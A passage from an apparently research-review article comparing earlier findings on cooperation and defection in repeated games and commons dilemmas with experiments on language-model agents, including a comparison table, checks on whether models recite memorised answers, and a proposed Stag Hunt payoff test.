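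In another approach, a language model writes an agent's policy as a computer program and revises it after seeing the results. The programs in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* can directly read every agent's position in Cleanup, so their success or failure shows little about agents that see only part of their world.

### Which mechanisms reappear

The table compares findings from reward-trained agents or repeated-game theory with the language-model experiments above.

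| Earlier finding | Language-model agents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One slip can set off lasting retaliation | Silent agents fell into mutual defection | Confirmed |
| Slow retaliation invites defection | True at 5 and 10 seconds, less so at 15 and 20 | Partly confirmed |
| Reputation needs enough information | A shorter record weakened cooperation | Confirmed, older models |
| Longer histories help cooperation | Longer recall eroded it | Contradicted |
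| Agents strip a shared resource | Every team did so in Harvest | Confirmed |
| Agents leave cleaning to others | Most models did, two kept cleaning high | Mostly confirmed |
| Punishment can cost more than it brings | True of one model out of three | Mixed |
| Random exploration breaks up cooperation | No direct counterpart | Untested |
| Not knowing which game it is can help | No experiment hid this | Untested |
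| A narrow view causes the failure | No experiment varied only the view | Untested |

None of these experiments changed the payoffs midway either, so they don't show how quickly a cooperating pair would detect a new incentive to defect. Researchers could fill several of these gaps easily. To widen an agent's view, they only have to put more of the map into its prompt, and they can test the same model under all four combinations of view and reward without retraining it.

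### Are the models reciting what they have read?

Language models are trained on text about tit-for-tat and the tragedy of the commons, so their moves might repeat a textbook answer instead of responding to the situation. Vallinder and Hughes raise a version of this worry themselves: a particular game may appear more often in one model's training data than in another's.

Researchers usually rename the options to check that a model isn't just reacting to particular words. GPT-4 stayed unforgiving when Akata and colleagues replaced the words for cooperation and defection with neutral letters, changed points to dollars or coins, and tried two cover stories. Affonso used random letters throughout. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), translating the GovSim prompts into Japanese made no significant difference. These checks rule out a reaction to wording, but a model can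 still recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma from its payoffs.

In GovSim, models did better with a story about fish than with one about sheep on a pasture or factories on a river, although the arithmetic was identical. Their training data may have included more about overfishing, or, as Piatti and colleagues suggest, the other two stories may be harder because they involve two quantities instead of one.

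Unfamiliar rules are a stronger test. In the Cleanup version of *OpenSocialJax*, seven tool effects fall on seven of 16 possible pairs of tools, which allows

$$\frac{16!}{9!} = 57{,}657{,}600$$

sets of rules. No model could have memorised the right one, and agents had to find it by experiment. The dilemma itself was still familiar, and an agent that recognises a commons can recall that commons tend to collapse. But recall alone doesn't explain why the same Claude model first held back in Harvest and then stopped after watching others strip the trees, or why it stopped sooner or later depending on its teammates.

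The spread between models is also hard to explain as recitation, because developers draw on much the same public text, but their models cooperated between 1.5 and 71.5 per cent of the time. Affonso attributes the difference to how each developer later trains its models, though he can't confirm this from his data.

A language model's ability to match human behaviour doesn't show whether the findings carry over to agents built on it. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reproduced people's average choices in known games, but a model could have learned those from published results. The paper also registered predictions for new games in advance, which will be a better test once people have played them.

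A more direct test would keep the familiar form of the game but change one payoff so that the textbook answer is wrong. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator drops from 5 to 2 while mutual cooperation still pays 3, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt. A model that defects because the game resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma would still defect against a reliable cooperator, earning 2 points per round instead of 3.
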